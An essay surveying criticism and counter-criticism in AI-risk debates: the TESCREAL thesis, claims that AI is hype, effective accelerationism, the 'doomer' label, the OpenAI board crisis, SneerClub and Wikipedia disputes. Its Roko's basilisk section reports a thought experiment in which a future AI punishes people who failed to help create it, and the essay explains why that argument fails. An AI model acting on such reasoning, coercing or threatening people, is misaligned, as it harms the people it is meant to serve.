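Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the critics' argument that the seven ideologies belong together because they share members, donors and a belief that technology will bring either paradise or apocalypse. The critics trace these ideologies to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children, and argue that this inheritance explains why so many powerful people treat AGI as an obvious goal. They also argue that nobody can build AGI safely, because a system meant to do anything has no defined job to test it against.

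The claim that the seven views form one bundle is easiest to defend for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who fit most of the labels. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an article in Asterisk, also grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions most people would find odd, such as that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. But shared assumptions don't make two people part of the same ideology, just as Republicans and Democrats differ despite both believing in elections. Critics go wrong when they assume that anyone who holds one of the seven views holds the rest, since many effective altruists worry about AI and have no wish to become posthuman.

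Torres replies that the accelerationists and the doomers want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That is a fair description of some of them, but the disagreement over probability matters a great deal. It is why Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. Gebru also says that Hinton and Bengio, two of the best-known scientists who warn of extinction, were never part of the bundle, so it cannot by itself explain their warnings. She suspects that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, but offers no evidence beyond the timing.

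### Ancestry

Transhumanism has a clear historical link to eugenics. Huxley wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and reformers tried to control breeding across whole populations. From 1909 until 1979, California sterilised people it judged unfit. The second wave grew out of genetic engineering, and its defenders say it could enhance individuals within a generation. They call it "liberal" because people would choose it for themselves, although Torres expects that in practice it would restrict freedom too.

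The link to eugenics is much weaker for the movements at the end of the TESCREAL acronym, such as effective altruism. Effective altruism's early members were mostly concerned with global poverty, and it is hard to see what someone who joined to pay for malaria nets took from Huxley. Gebru points out that eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible, but so did the people who campaigned against them, so the shared aim is weak evidence of a link.

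Tracing a belief to its origins, however accurately, does not show that it is false. For example, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed statistical correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination. Gebru and Torres answer that eugenic attitudes have persisted too. They quote messages from a 1996 Extropian mailing list that ranked races by intelligence, and they note that leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer on race and IQ. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100.

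This is better evidence than genealogy because it concerns what people in the movements have said and done. But selected examples cannot show how common such attitudes are among thousands of members. Someone with racist views might also be right about whether a powerful machine would resist being switched off. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics trace all alignment concerns to eugenics and use the link to deny the field's legitimacy. Used that way, the argument is boundary work and lets critics avoid examining the technical claim.

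### Does the ideology explain the race?

Gebru and Torres have good evidence about who started several of the leading AI companies. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, using a term that came from Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. DeepMind's early backers included Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, all of whom Gebru and Torres place in the bundle. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

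But the ambition to build AGI is older than these movements. John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities" in 1955, more than thirty years before the Extropy Institute existed. Commercial motives could also explain the later investment more simply. Google was improving its search engine, and Microsoft, which reportedly put $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023, could want a share of a popular product without believing in Cosmism. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds a broader source for AI executives' outlook in technological determinism, the belief that technology is the main force behind social change, and treats transhumanism as one expression of that outlook. Ideology probably mattered most in the early years, when few ordinary investors would fund AGI.

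Torres also believes that the ideology itself is dangerous. After reading about utopian movements that became violent, Torres concluded that people who expect paradise, and who think good ends justify the means, can excuse almost anything. Brennan replies that rationalists and effective altruists debate repugnant thought experiments, as moral philosophers generally do, but that Torres has little evidence of anyone acting on them. The big donors still give to people alive today. Brennan also says that the movement universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud, though this doesn't prove that the movement's ideas had no part in it.

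James Hughes, a longtime transhumanist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, object more harshly. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse Gebru and Torres of blaming a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They discussed the acronym again on the podcast Bungacast (2025). Hughes and Sennesh dislike many of the same billionaires, but say each of the seven philosophies also has a progressive wing that the TESCREAL label hides.

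The argument rests on public grants, conferences and friendships, so "conspiracy" is too strong a word for it. Gebru and Torres also acknowledge that many people working towards AGI don't hold these views and may be unaware of them. But their reasoning is hard to disprove when they treat hope and alarm as "two sides of the same coin". Musk signed the pause letter and founded his own AI company within months, which Gebru considers perfectly consistent. She may be right, but if signing a letter against AGI and trying to build it both count as signs of the ideology, it is difficult to say what would count as evidence against the argument.

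*Robots are Racist*, a mocking reply in Pirate Wires, complains that Gebru describes men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. That description once fit Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build AGI and changed his mind over the next few years.

The acronym remained in use after these objections. *Whose Safety?* used it in November 2026 to argue that AI safety leaves Black people out of the humanity it proposes to save, and the media critic Jeff Jarvis also used it that year.

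### Systems without a defined job

The engineering conclusion does not depend on this history. An engineer can test a program that detects one crop disease by showing it healthy and diseased leaves and counting the mistakes, but nobody can write such a test for a system that is supposed to do whatever its users ask. Gebru and Torres's example is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including antisemitism and crushed glass.

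Many people who fear extinction would agree that nobody knows how to test AGI adequately. But being unable to test a system completely does not mean it cannot be built safely. Hospitals cannot test surgeons in every possible situation, so they rely on training, supervision and the power to dismiss them. Whether anything similar could work for AGI is an open question, though Gebru and Torres are rather quick to treat it as settled.

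Systems with a narrow purpose can also cause harm. The software that led police to Williams was built for one task, as was the Facebook translation tool that in 2017 turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", after which Israeli police arrested him. If someone looks for such failures beforehand, a clear specification makes them easier to find.

### The claim that AI is mostly hype

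Gebru and Torres's argument could be right even if AI turned out to be extremely powerful. Bender and Hanna make a separate claim, that AI is "a con". They call "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, including software that recommends films, sets bail or generates text. Selling them under one name makes people more willing to trust the bail software because a chatbot sounds clever. They do praise some of this software, including spell-checkers and programs that show radiologists which part of a scan needs attention.

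The critics' doubts about chatbots come from linguistics. A word has a form, which is its spelling or sound, and a meaning. In their view, a language model learns which forms tend to follow which, and the reader supplies the meaning. Users of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA similarly felt understood by a program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. The critics therefore call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

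Events have gone against the critics on capabilities. Bender said on KQED in 2025 that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do", and *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, summarises the book as denying that AI will seriously help science. But AI can now produce new mathematical proofs good enough to impress one of the world's best mathematicians, as the same review points out, and it can do large parts of a programmer's work. The ELIZA explanation doesn't work here, because whether a proof is valid or a program runs doesn't depend on how generously someone reads it.

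The 2020 warning about misdirected research has also held up poorly, at least as a forecast of what larger language models could do. Whether these models understand anything is a separate, philosophical question, and Bender could still maintain that they don't.

Bender and Hanna's financial predictions have a more mixed record. In late 2024, at what felt like "the height of the AI hype bubble", they wrote that many AI startups, Anthropic among those they discussed, had no clear path to making serious money. A year later, some technology companies' valuations had reached record levels, according to KQED, so 2024 was not the height. Those valuations could still reflect a bubble, and around the same time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company still had to work out how to make money from Sora, its new video app.

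Most of the present-harms case holds despite these failures, and some of it gets stronger. Apps that "undress" schoolgirls in photographs do more damage as image generators improve. Improving a model doesn't raise the wages of the people who label its data or mean that artists have agreed to the use of their work. The review calls it strange that Bender and Hanna expect AI to replace workers without making work more productive, but this can happen when an employer believes the sales pitch and replaces good staff with something worse. Investors can make the same mistake. The chief technology officer of Lesan, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, at a time when the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages.

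## The accelerationists' case: fear as the greater danger

Accelerationists oppose the restraints that both ethics critics and people who fear extinction want to place on AI companies. They expect AI to cure diseases and make almost everything cheaper, and they worry that frightened voters and officials will stop its development first.

### From late-night chats to a manifesto

The movement grew out of conversations among bored engineers early in the Covid pandemic. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, describes a handful of them meeting at night on Twitter Spaces, an audio chat service. Many worked for big technology companies and used pseudonyms to complain safely. One, who called himself Beff Jezos after Amazon's founder, thought his colleagues had learned to hate themselves because everyone told them they were bad. He wanted an ideology "where the engineers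 and builders are heroes".

In May 2022 he announced effective accelerationism in a tweet that he later admitted was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. Another pseudonymous writer, Swarthy, explained the idea in a newsletter. The name mocks effective altruism by replacing "altruism" with "accelerationism", a term associated with the British philosopher Nick Land. According to Roose's *The Automation Race*, Land had written years earlier that capitalism and AI would together outrun people's ability to contain them. Land later endorsed far-right ideas about race.

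Older followers of Land were unimpressed by the new movement, which one of them called "a centrist accelerationism" in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, largely agreed, describing himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as nonpartisan.

Tan and Marc Andreessen gave the movement a much larger audience. In October 2023 Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, some 5,200 words in praise of technology and markets. He lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "sustainability" among its "enemies". He ends with a list of patron saints that begins with two of the movement's founders, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, and also includes Adam Smith and the Ayn Rand character John Galt. The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the essay's spirit in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*,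 on his blog Noahpinion. Axios complained in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) that Andreessen ignored or belittled evidence of harm.

### The argument from physics

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), Beff Jezos and Bayeslord tried to derive the movement's aims from thermodynamics. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter can rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of the energy around it. They conclude that the universe favours anything that captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy. Living things do this and also copy themselves, which makes evolution a special case of the process. Intelligence speeds it up, because an animal that can think finds new food without waiting for its descendants to evolve.

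Companies and states compete for resources too, so the founders regard capitalism as a kind of intelligence. They expect machines to carry the process further, and they conclude that people should help it along and follow "the will of the universe".

The founders' physics is shaky, because the theorem they name conflates three separate results. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, suspects that they chose such terms to impress technologists. But even correct physics would only describe what tends to happen, not whether it is good. A reader of the founders' notes made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

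According to a contributor to the EA Forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, accelerationists tend to answer that anyone who fights the universe will lose. This reply undermines their campaign against people trying to slow acceleration down, because there is no need to oppose them if nobody can stop it. If they can stop it, the future is still open, and accelerationists have to explain why the one they want is better.

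The founders also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they would accept machines as humanity's successors. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argues that this, taken seriously, is a plan for human extinction. Andreessen, by contrast, calls the combination of technology and markets "pro-human" and says that all the machines work for us. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, his June 2023 essay for a16z, he writes that AI will no more come alive than your toaster will. The movement's best-known texts thus disagree about what AI might become, and Andreessen's case doesn't depend on the physics.

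### Lives lost to delay

Effective altruists often argue that people can be responsible for deaths they fail to prevent, and Andreessen's moral argument is similar. If AI would find a cure sooner, some patients will die because of a delay, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He adds that the public would bear most of the financial loss from a delay. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create.

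Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked who was trying to slow AI in science and medicine. Few people are, but the pause letter covered general-purpose systems, which scientists also use. In *Mother Jones*, a critic objected that maternal deaths, homelessness and many other problems already have solutions that governments decline to fund. That is a good reason to fund those solutions, but it doesn't address diseases that nobody can yet treat.

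Whether a delay is justified depends mainly on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a one-year pause postponed treatments that would have saved a million people. With eight billion people alive, the pause would still save lives in expectation if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 5% might well expect a pause to do this. Andreessen, who considers the risk a superstition, would count only the million deaths, and calling them "murder" assumes he is right about the risk.

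### Rules that suit the biggest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A large company may welcome licences and audits because it can afford them and a new rival can't. Andreessen explains this using "Baptists and bootleggers", a pairing the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. In Andreessen's version, as Fortune (2023) summarises it, devout Baptists wanted Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining America, and bootleggers stood to get rich by selling it illegally. In his analogy, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to keep out competitors.

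Andreessen cites as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger. The example is ambiguous because several of them had already grown by taking over failing rivals in 2008.

The capture argument is a good reason to read a proposed rule carefully, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary. Alcohol damages the liver whether or not bootleggers profited from Prohibition. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, for instance by regulating only models that are very expensive to train. Accelerationists can reply that big companies will help write the technical standards, and that a later government may extend the rules to everyone.

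Andreessen also counts people with salaries or grants for criticising AI as probable bootleggers, and others later alleged a funded campaign. His own firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, so by the same test he is a probable bootlegger too. He concedes that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. But a few paragraphs later he says the position of people who fear extinction is so extreme that he questions their motives.

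### Who would control AI

Accelerationists fear what a government, or a few companies working with one, could do with AI if nobody else had it. Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever decides what it may say would have enormous power. He bases this fear on his experience of social media, where companies began by removing material that almost everyone condemns, such as child pornography, and where, in his account, activists and officials then demanded the removal of more and more legal speech.

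Beff Jezos and Bayeslord add that central planners have to rely on simple models of a complicated society, and that nobody below them can correct their mistakes. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, many competing AI projects should find good uses for the technology faster than a few supervised ones. Most accelerationists therefore want developers to release their models for anyone to download.

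But selection improves a population by eliminating its failures. That is tolerable when a failure is a bankrupt startup, but it is no use if one failed experiment could kill everyone. An accelerationist would answer that nobody has shown such an experiment to be possible, whereas governments have often abused concentrated power. The point about governments is fair, but removing regulation spreads power only if many organisations can afford to build the best models. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) also objects that the slogan "accelerate or die" is itself authoritarian because it treats one future as inevitable and puts it above human dignity.

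### Old panics

Andreessen thinks people are panicking about AI as they once did about electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He recommends Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old warnings about new technology. He also points out that forecasters spent the 2010s predicting mass unemployment from automation, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

A collection of mistaken warnings can't show how often warnings are mistaken. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton correctly warned that lead in petrol would poison people, but companies went on selling it for decades. Andreessen concedes that many technologies have done harm and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. Past false alarms are therefore a reason to be slow to believe a new alarm, but not a reason to ignore the one about AI.

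Engineers have generally defended their inventions against a nervous public, as Asparouhova points out in The New Atlantis, but some of the people most worried about AI helped to build it. Andreessen suspects them of boasting, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's regrets about the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Boasting might explain why a chief executive would warn about his own product, but it is a less convincing explanation for Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

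Andreessen's direct answer to the extinction argument is that AI is not alive and so cannot want anything. But the rationalists' argument about power only requires an AI to pursue goals the way a chess program does, without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks rationalists what evidence would prove them wrong and how anyone would know that danger was near.

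### Badges and jokes

Most people first saw e/acc as a label after someone's name in an online profile. Anyone could add it, and an unknown programmer who did so shared a label with Andreessen and Tan. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people" and counts at least seven variants of e/acc alone. She also quotes the design lecturer Ruby Justice Thelot, who thought people were drawn to e/acc because they were told that they were doing something good and had a common enemy.

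Pseudonyms protected engineers from their employers and let them exaggerate. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was running an AI hardware startup. Verdon described himself as "just a gentle Canadian" and said algorithms amplified his character's intensity.

Jokes spread faster than essays on thermodynamics, and they made the movement hard to criticise. Anyone who objected to a wild claim seemed to have missed the joke, though some followers clearly meant such claims seriously. The musician Grimes, who was friendly with the founders, warned them that they were "freaking people out" and encouraging calls for regulation. The founders' serious statements were milder. Bayeslord said he supported alignment work as valuable "reliability engineering", but wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

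The journalist Max Read, quoted in Observational Epidemiology (2023), dismissed e/acc as "an affective organizer for bored men over 35 with MBAs". He was right about how much the mood mattered, but dismissing the movement this way also avoids the arguments about delay and capture, which don't depend on who makes them.

### "Doomer" and "decel"

"Doomer" is older than the quarrel over AI. By 2008 people were using it in online forums about peak oil, the theory that oil production would soon decline and industrial society would collapse as a result. Hemenway (2010) wrote in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* that many members disliked the label, but he admitted that plenty of them did have "an apocalyptic bent". In 2018 users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a young man in a dark beanie who smokes and has given up on life. He was one of several characters modelled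 on "boomer", a word young people were soon using to dismiss their elders. Writers on climate change then applied "doomer" to people who thought it was too late to prevent disaster.

The word "doomer" suggests someone who has given up, so it is a poor fit for people who sign petitions and change careers to prevent a catastrophe. People also disagree about what it means. One essayist writes in *Some reasons to not say doomer* that they had assumed it meant someone who put the chance of catastrophe above roughly 80%, but a few people they asked at a party gave other definitions. Some people use it for anyone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to guard against, which would include the company heads who signed the extinction statement.

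The same essayist worries that the label turns a conclusion into an identity. When someone says "Given the evidence, I think this is likely," listeners hear a description of the speaker. They can then attribute the belief to a gloomy temperament without examining the reasons for it. The label may also make it harder for the speaker to change position, since that would mean leaving a group.

Andreessen uses "doomer" even more broadly, applying it also to people who worry about hate speech or lost jobs. This puts the ethics critics in the same category as the people whose extinction warnings they reject, so a response to one group can seem to answer both.

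"Decel" is short for decelerationist. It rhymes with "incel", a name for men who are bitter about having no sexual partners, and the variant "safetycel" makes the insult plainer. The label covers both people who want to ban advanced AI and people who want companies to test it before release, although the two groups want very different laws. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* describes the result as a view in which good accelerationists battle evil decels.

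Some people labelled doomers have adopted the word, including Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. "Rats", for rationalists, may have begun as an insult but is now mild, and "doomer" could change in the same way. People also keep using "doomer" because they lack a better term, as "AI safety" now covers many people who don't expect extinction.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The following Tuesday, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, he was reinstated and most of the directors lost their seats. Accelerationists had an explanation by Saturday. Andreessen posted "E/acc!", and Beff Jezos wrote that nobody would trust effective altruists and doomers again, as Lichtenberg reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen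 is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (2023). Khosla, whose firm was an investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*.

Reporters also needed an explanation, and this one had two sides with memorable names. Lichtenberg presented the crisis as accelerationists against doomers while acknowledging that the board's exact reasons were unknown. The Free Press called it a fight over the soul of Silicon Valley, and The Independent used it to introduce e/acc to British readers. White wrote in Citation Needed that the phrase began to enter the mainstream at this point, but objected that the two-sided story left out everyone working on the harm AI was already doing.

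The crisis was only one cause of the attention. Andreessen's manifesto had appeared a month earlier, and hundreds of people had already danced under an "Accelerate or Die" banner at a San Francisco nightclub. *Forbes* unmasked Verdon less than two weeks after Altman's return. There is little sign that the movement affected the outcome at OpenAI, where staff and investors had more obvious reasons to want Altman back. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

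## Mockery: the case for refusing to debate, and what ridicule does to an argument

Accelerationists joke to win followers, and most are also willing to argue. SneerClub's members joke about rationalists but generally refuse to argue with them. Researchers have tested several of the members' reasons for refusing, though on other topics.

### Why SneerClub won't debate

In a thread in the *r/SneerClub archives*, a newcomer who had searched for "effective altruism" asked what the forum was for. A member answered that it mocks the "bad philosophy, science, and politics" of self-described rationalists who, in the member's view, merely give their biases "a scientific veneer". Another said few members want to waste time arguing with people who should know better.

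Members also doubt that rebuttals work. In a second thread in the *r/SneerClub archives*, one says that debunking a claim with citations gives its defenders "an open goal", because they attack the source and refuse to change their minds. Another thinks debunking is still worthwhile when a source is so bad that anyone who cites it deserves scorn, and gives writing on IQ as the example.

The refusal to debate matters most on the subject of race. SneerClub's rules bar members from debating "race scientists", whom the moderators ban. Unlike ridicule, debating whether some races are naturally less intelligent treats the question as open, and that gives people who believe it legitimacy even if they lose the argument.

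Some members came to this view after trying to debate. The Reddit forum for readers of Slate Star Codex used to host a "Culture War" thread, where people posted thousands of comments a week on race, gender and immigration under rules that required courtesy. Two former participants described it in the comments on Scott Aaronson's *De-sneering my life* (2019). One, signing as "sad anon", said they had argued calmly against white nationalists for more than two years, then gave up because the white nationalists had more people and endless time: "If you try to debate white nationalists who outnumber you, you will lose." The other said that calling someone a white nationalist could get you banned. This commenter hated the sneering on SneerClub but moved there because people would at least use the term.

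Other readers replied that surveys showed most of the forum leaning left. Sad anon answered that right-wingers posted more often, so a left-leaning membership could still produce a right-leaning thread. Both claims may be true. Neither former participant was a typical reader, but their complaint is specific and does not come from enjoying cruelty.

The case for refusing to debate is weaker when the subject is AI, because a false belief about race can injure people simply by spreading, whereas someone who wrongly fears extinction mostly wastes money and effort. SneerClub's members also don't always follow their own rule. In the newcomer's thread, a reader who was considering a career in AI research asked why a member had called charities for existential risk "charlatan land". Someone replied with several hundred words, arguing that intelligence may be a set of trade-offs with no single quantity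 to maximise, and that a clever machine might lack the materials to wipe anyone out. The writer added that rationalists can't derive their probabilities from evidence, so they plug in numbers that feel right. Although the forum's members generally say that arguments can't change people's minds, the reader thanked the writer and began to lean towards global health or animal welfare.

### Bullying

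Sneer Club's founders took the name from Yudkowsky's earlier description of "sneer clubs," which they put in their sidebar. The wiki entry *Sneer Club* preserves the passage, in which he wrote that such groups attract people high in "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). His example was atheists who meet to sneer at believers. Yudkowsky is an atheist too, but he thought being right about God did not make such a club any healthier. He qualified nearly every sentence with "I suspect" or "I expect" and offered no data.

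At least one SneerClub member accepts part of this. In a thread in the *r/SneerClub archives* about the forum's origins, the member says that any forum for mocking a group will attract a disproportionate number of hostile people, however much the group deserves mockery, and that only strict moderation might prevent this.

Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas who writes about quantum computing and is friendly with the rationalists, was a regular target. He spent hours every week reading what SneerClub's members wrote about him and lay awake wondering how to make them hate him less. Members of the forum urged him to stop reading it. He did so in early 2019 and called it an unmitigated improvement to his life. He partly blamed himself for the trouble, because childhood bullying had left a part of him that kept looking for proof that people despised nerds.

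Aaronson's most useful criticism is in an earlier post, *Not the critic who counts*, which compares SneerClub with RoastMe, a forum where users post photographs of themselves for strangers to insult. After enough browsing, he noticed that the insulters could ridicule anybody, however attractive or interesting. If ridicule works equally well on every target, a successful joke is no evidence that the target is wrong.

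This argument applies best to jokes about a person's looks or motives. A joke that quotes a foolish sentence at least lets readers judge the sentence, if the quotation is fair. Aaronson thinks SneerClub's quotations often aren't. He also complained that its members never discuss the actual questions about AI, such as whether anything could be vastly more intelligent than a human. The exchange with the would-be researcher is an exception, though a polite outsider started it.

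A commenter, Eli Schiff, told Aaronson that criticism needn't be constructive and that sneering has a place alongside satire. Some rationalists worry that they dismiss sincere criticism because it sounds like mockery, a mistake that the essay *Typical Sneer Fallacy* names in its title.

A LessWrong user tried to get the two forums talking by asking each what it would tell the other to "bridge the 'worldview gap'". A SneerClub moderator removed the question there. LessWrong's norm of steelmanning evidently has limits when the opponents are rude. *A really simplistic experiment for LessWrong* records that people on LessWrong compared SneerClub's members to pigs and to chimpanzees throwing excrement, and that one predicted they cared about nothing except status. A few objected, and the user who had asked the question retracted the post.

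### Roko's basilisk

The story that SneerClub's members and other critics have used most often against LessWrong began on 23 July 2010, when a regular contributor called Roko posted an argument about punishment by a future AI.

At the time, Yudkowsky hoped to design a "Friendly" AI that would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Roko suggested that such an AI might adopt a policy of punishing anyone who had known about existential risk but had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. About 150,000 people die every day, so an AI able to save them would want to have been built sooner. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, and the AI would arrive earlier. The threat could influence only people who had thought of it, so reading the post seemed to put a reader in danger. The idea later became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary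 reptile that kills with a glance.

Yudkowsky had been developing a theory of decision-making in which two agents who can predict each other may cooperate without communicating. Roko argued that an AI might carry out a threat for the same reason that such an agent would keep a promise, even though punishing people afterwards can't change what they did.

Roko's argument still fails. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, most people who replied to Roko rejected it. Nobody knows a future AI's reasoning in nearly enough detail to make the threat credible. The AI would also do better to let people believe the threat without using resources to carry it out. And nobody has a reason to blackmail an agent that is known to ignore blackmail.

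Roko wanted the designers of this AI to choose different goals that would rule out punishing the people who had tried to help. He was not asking for donations to build it.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that included "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and several sentences in capitals. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He deleted the post and its discussion within four hours, according to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*. The ban on the subject lasted about five years. In protest, one user threatened that each time a moderator deleted a post, they would email right-wing bloggers to make the end of the world very slightly more likely.

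Sceptics founded RationalWiki in 2007 to debunk pseudoscience, which it usually does with jokes. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about the affair to the site's page on LessWrong, writing that Yudkowsky was protecting his readers from an idea too horrible to know, and that "Yes they really do believe that." The paragraph grew into a long article. In July 2014 the magazine *Slate* published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which said that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the premises and that the basilisk was, for them, "quite literally forbidden knowledge". The popular web comic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk that November.

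### What people on LessWrong believed

There is good evidence that the idea frightened a few people. Roko wrote that it had given someone at Yudkowsky's institute terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky said in his deletion notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. RationalWiki reports that some people suffered even though they were fairly sure the problem was silly. Roko later wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to this one.

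There is little evidence that many people believed the argument. Gwern, a well-known LessWrong writer, thought only a few users took it very seriously. In a large change from the anonymous editor's first version, RationalWiki's later article concedes that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk as true, although it says they accept almost all of the premises.

Yudkowsky's own belief is harder to establish. In 2014 he said he had never thought Roko's version would work but had worried that somebody might fix it. He also said people shouldn't post possible information hazards on the internet. He had a reputation to protect by then, but in his 2010 comment he already doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger, which fits his later account fairly well. *Slate* also said that he banned the subject because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the AI to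 exist, but readers who remembered only the headline would have missed that distinction.

The ban spread the idea in several ways. People are curious about what others try to hide, a tendency called the Streisand effect after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The ban also suggested to outsiders that Yudkowsky took the argument seriously, since they supposed nobody would suppress an argument he thought was nonsense. It also kept LessWrong's users from explaining on their own site that they had rejected the idea. RationalWiki was the main source on it for years, and a commenter in *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong thread, thought Yudkowsky had no right to complain about that after censoring the subject himself.

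Some later accounts are more careful. By March 2026, Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* said that Yudkowsky had considered the idea a "potential information hazard", which is close to his own explanation. The scholarly paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* focuses more on how the thought experiment borrows from religious arguments, though it also says the post caused "uproar and anxiety". IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* still presents the story to a popular audience as a forbidden idea.

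Critics also use the basilisk against arguments that have nothing to do with it. The essay *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* calls it "even more unhinged than it sounds" and notes that it first appeared on a site belonging to Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's case that a powerful AI would pursue its own goals doesn't depend on blackmail from the future. But a reader who hears about the basilisk first may never read that case, so ridicule can defeat an argument that nobody has answered.

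### David Gerard and Wikipedia's sources

David Gerard, an Australian systems administrator living in Britain, has been active on RationalWiki, SneerClub and Wikipedia. The main account of his work, *Reliable Sources* (2024), is hostile. TracingWoodgrains, the pseudonymous writer who published it, used to take part in discussions around Scott Alexander's blog and warns readers of having "strong opinions about the matter".

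According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard has edited Wikipedia more than 200,000 times and RationalWiki more than 30,000. He also posted over 3,000 comments on LessWrong, starting in 2010, most of them friendly. He once praised the site for the number of "really smart people" there. He grew disgusted with the basilisk and with the site's tolerance for talk about race and IQ. He returned to RationalWiki's article on the basilisk hundreds of times.

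The dispute is mostly about Wikipedia's rules on evidence. Editors can't rely on their own experience and must cite published sources that other editors consider reliable. They keep a list that rates well-known publications, and a low rating lets an editor remove citations to a publication in bulk without arguing over each one. TracingWoodgrains says that Gerard has made more than 50,000 such edits and has judged publications by whether he likes their politics. On RationalWiki, for instance, he wrote of the *Huffington Post* that "The truth is not in them", but on Wikipedia he called it "a perfectly normal" news organisation. He wanted Wikipedia to ban *Quillette*, a magazine that often publishes critics of the left. TracingWoodgrains also alleges that Gerard gives interviews to journalists and then makes sure that someone adds the quotations to Wikipedia.

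Gerard declined to answer these charges, telling TracingWoodgrains that he couldn't see it as a productive use of his time and that the writer could "cobble together something from the extant public records". His remarks to other editors show that he thinks Wikipedia should cite reliable sources if they cover something, and that if none do, "the real world didn't care". He called *Quillette* "editorially incompetent" and said it had repeatedly published false information. When TracingWoodgrains's examples of bad reporting at another outlet, *PinkNews*, came up on Wikipedia, Gerard said that editors had looked into them and that the examples "didn't check out at all".

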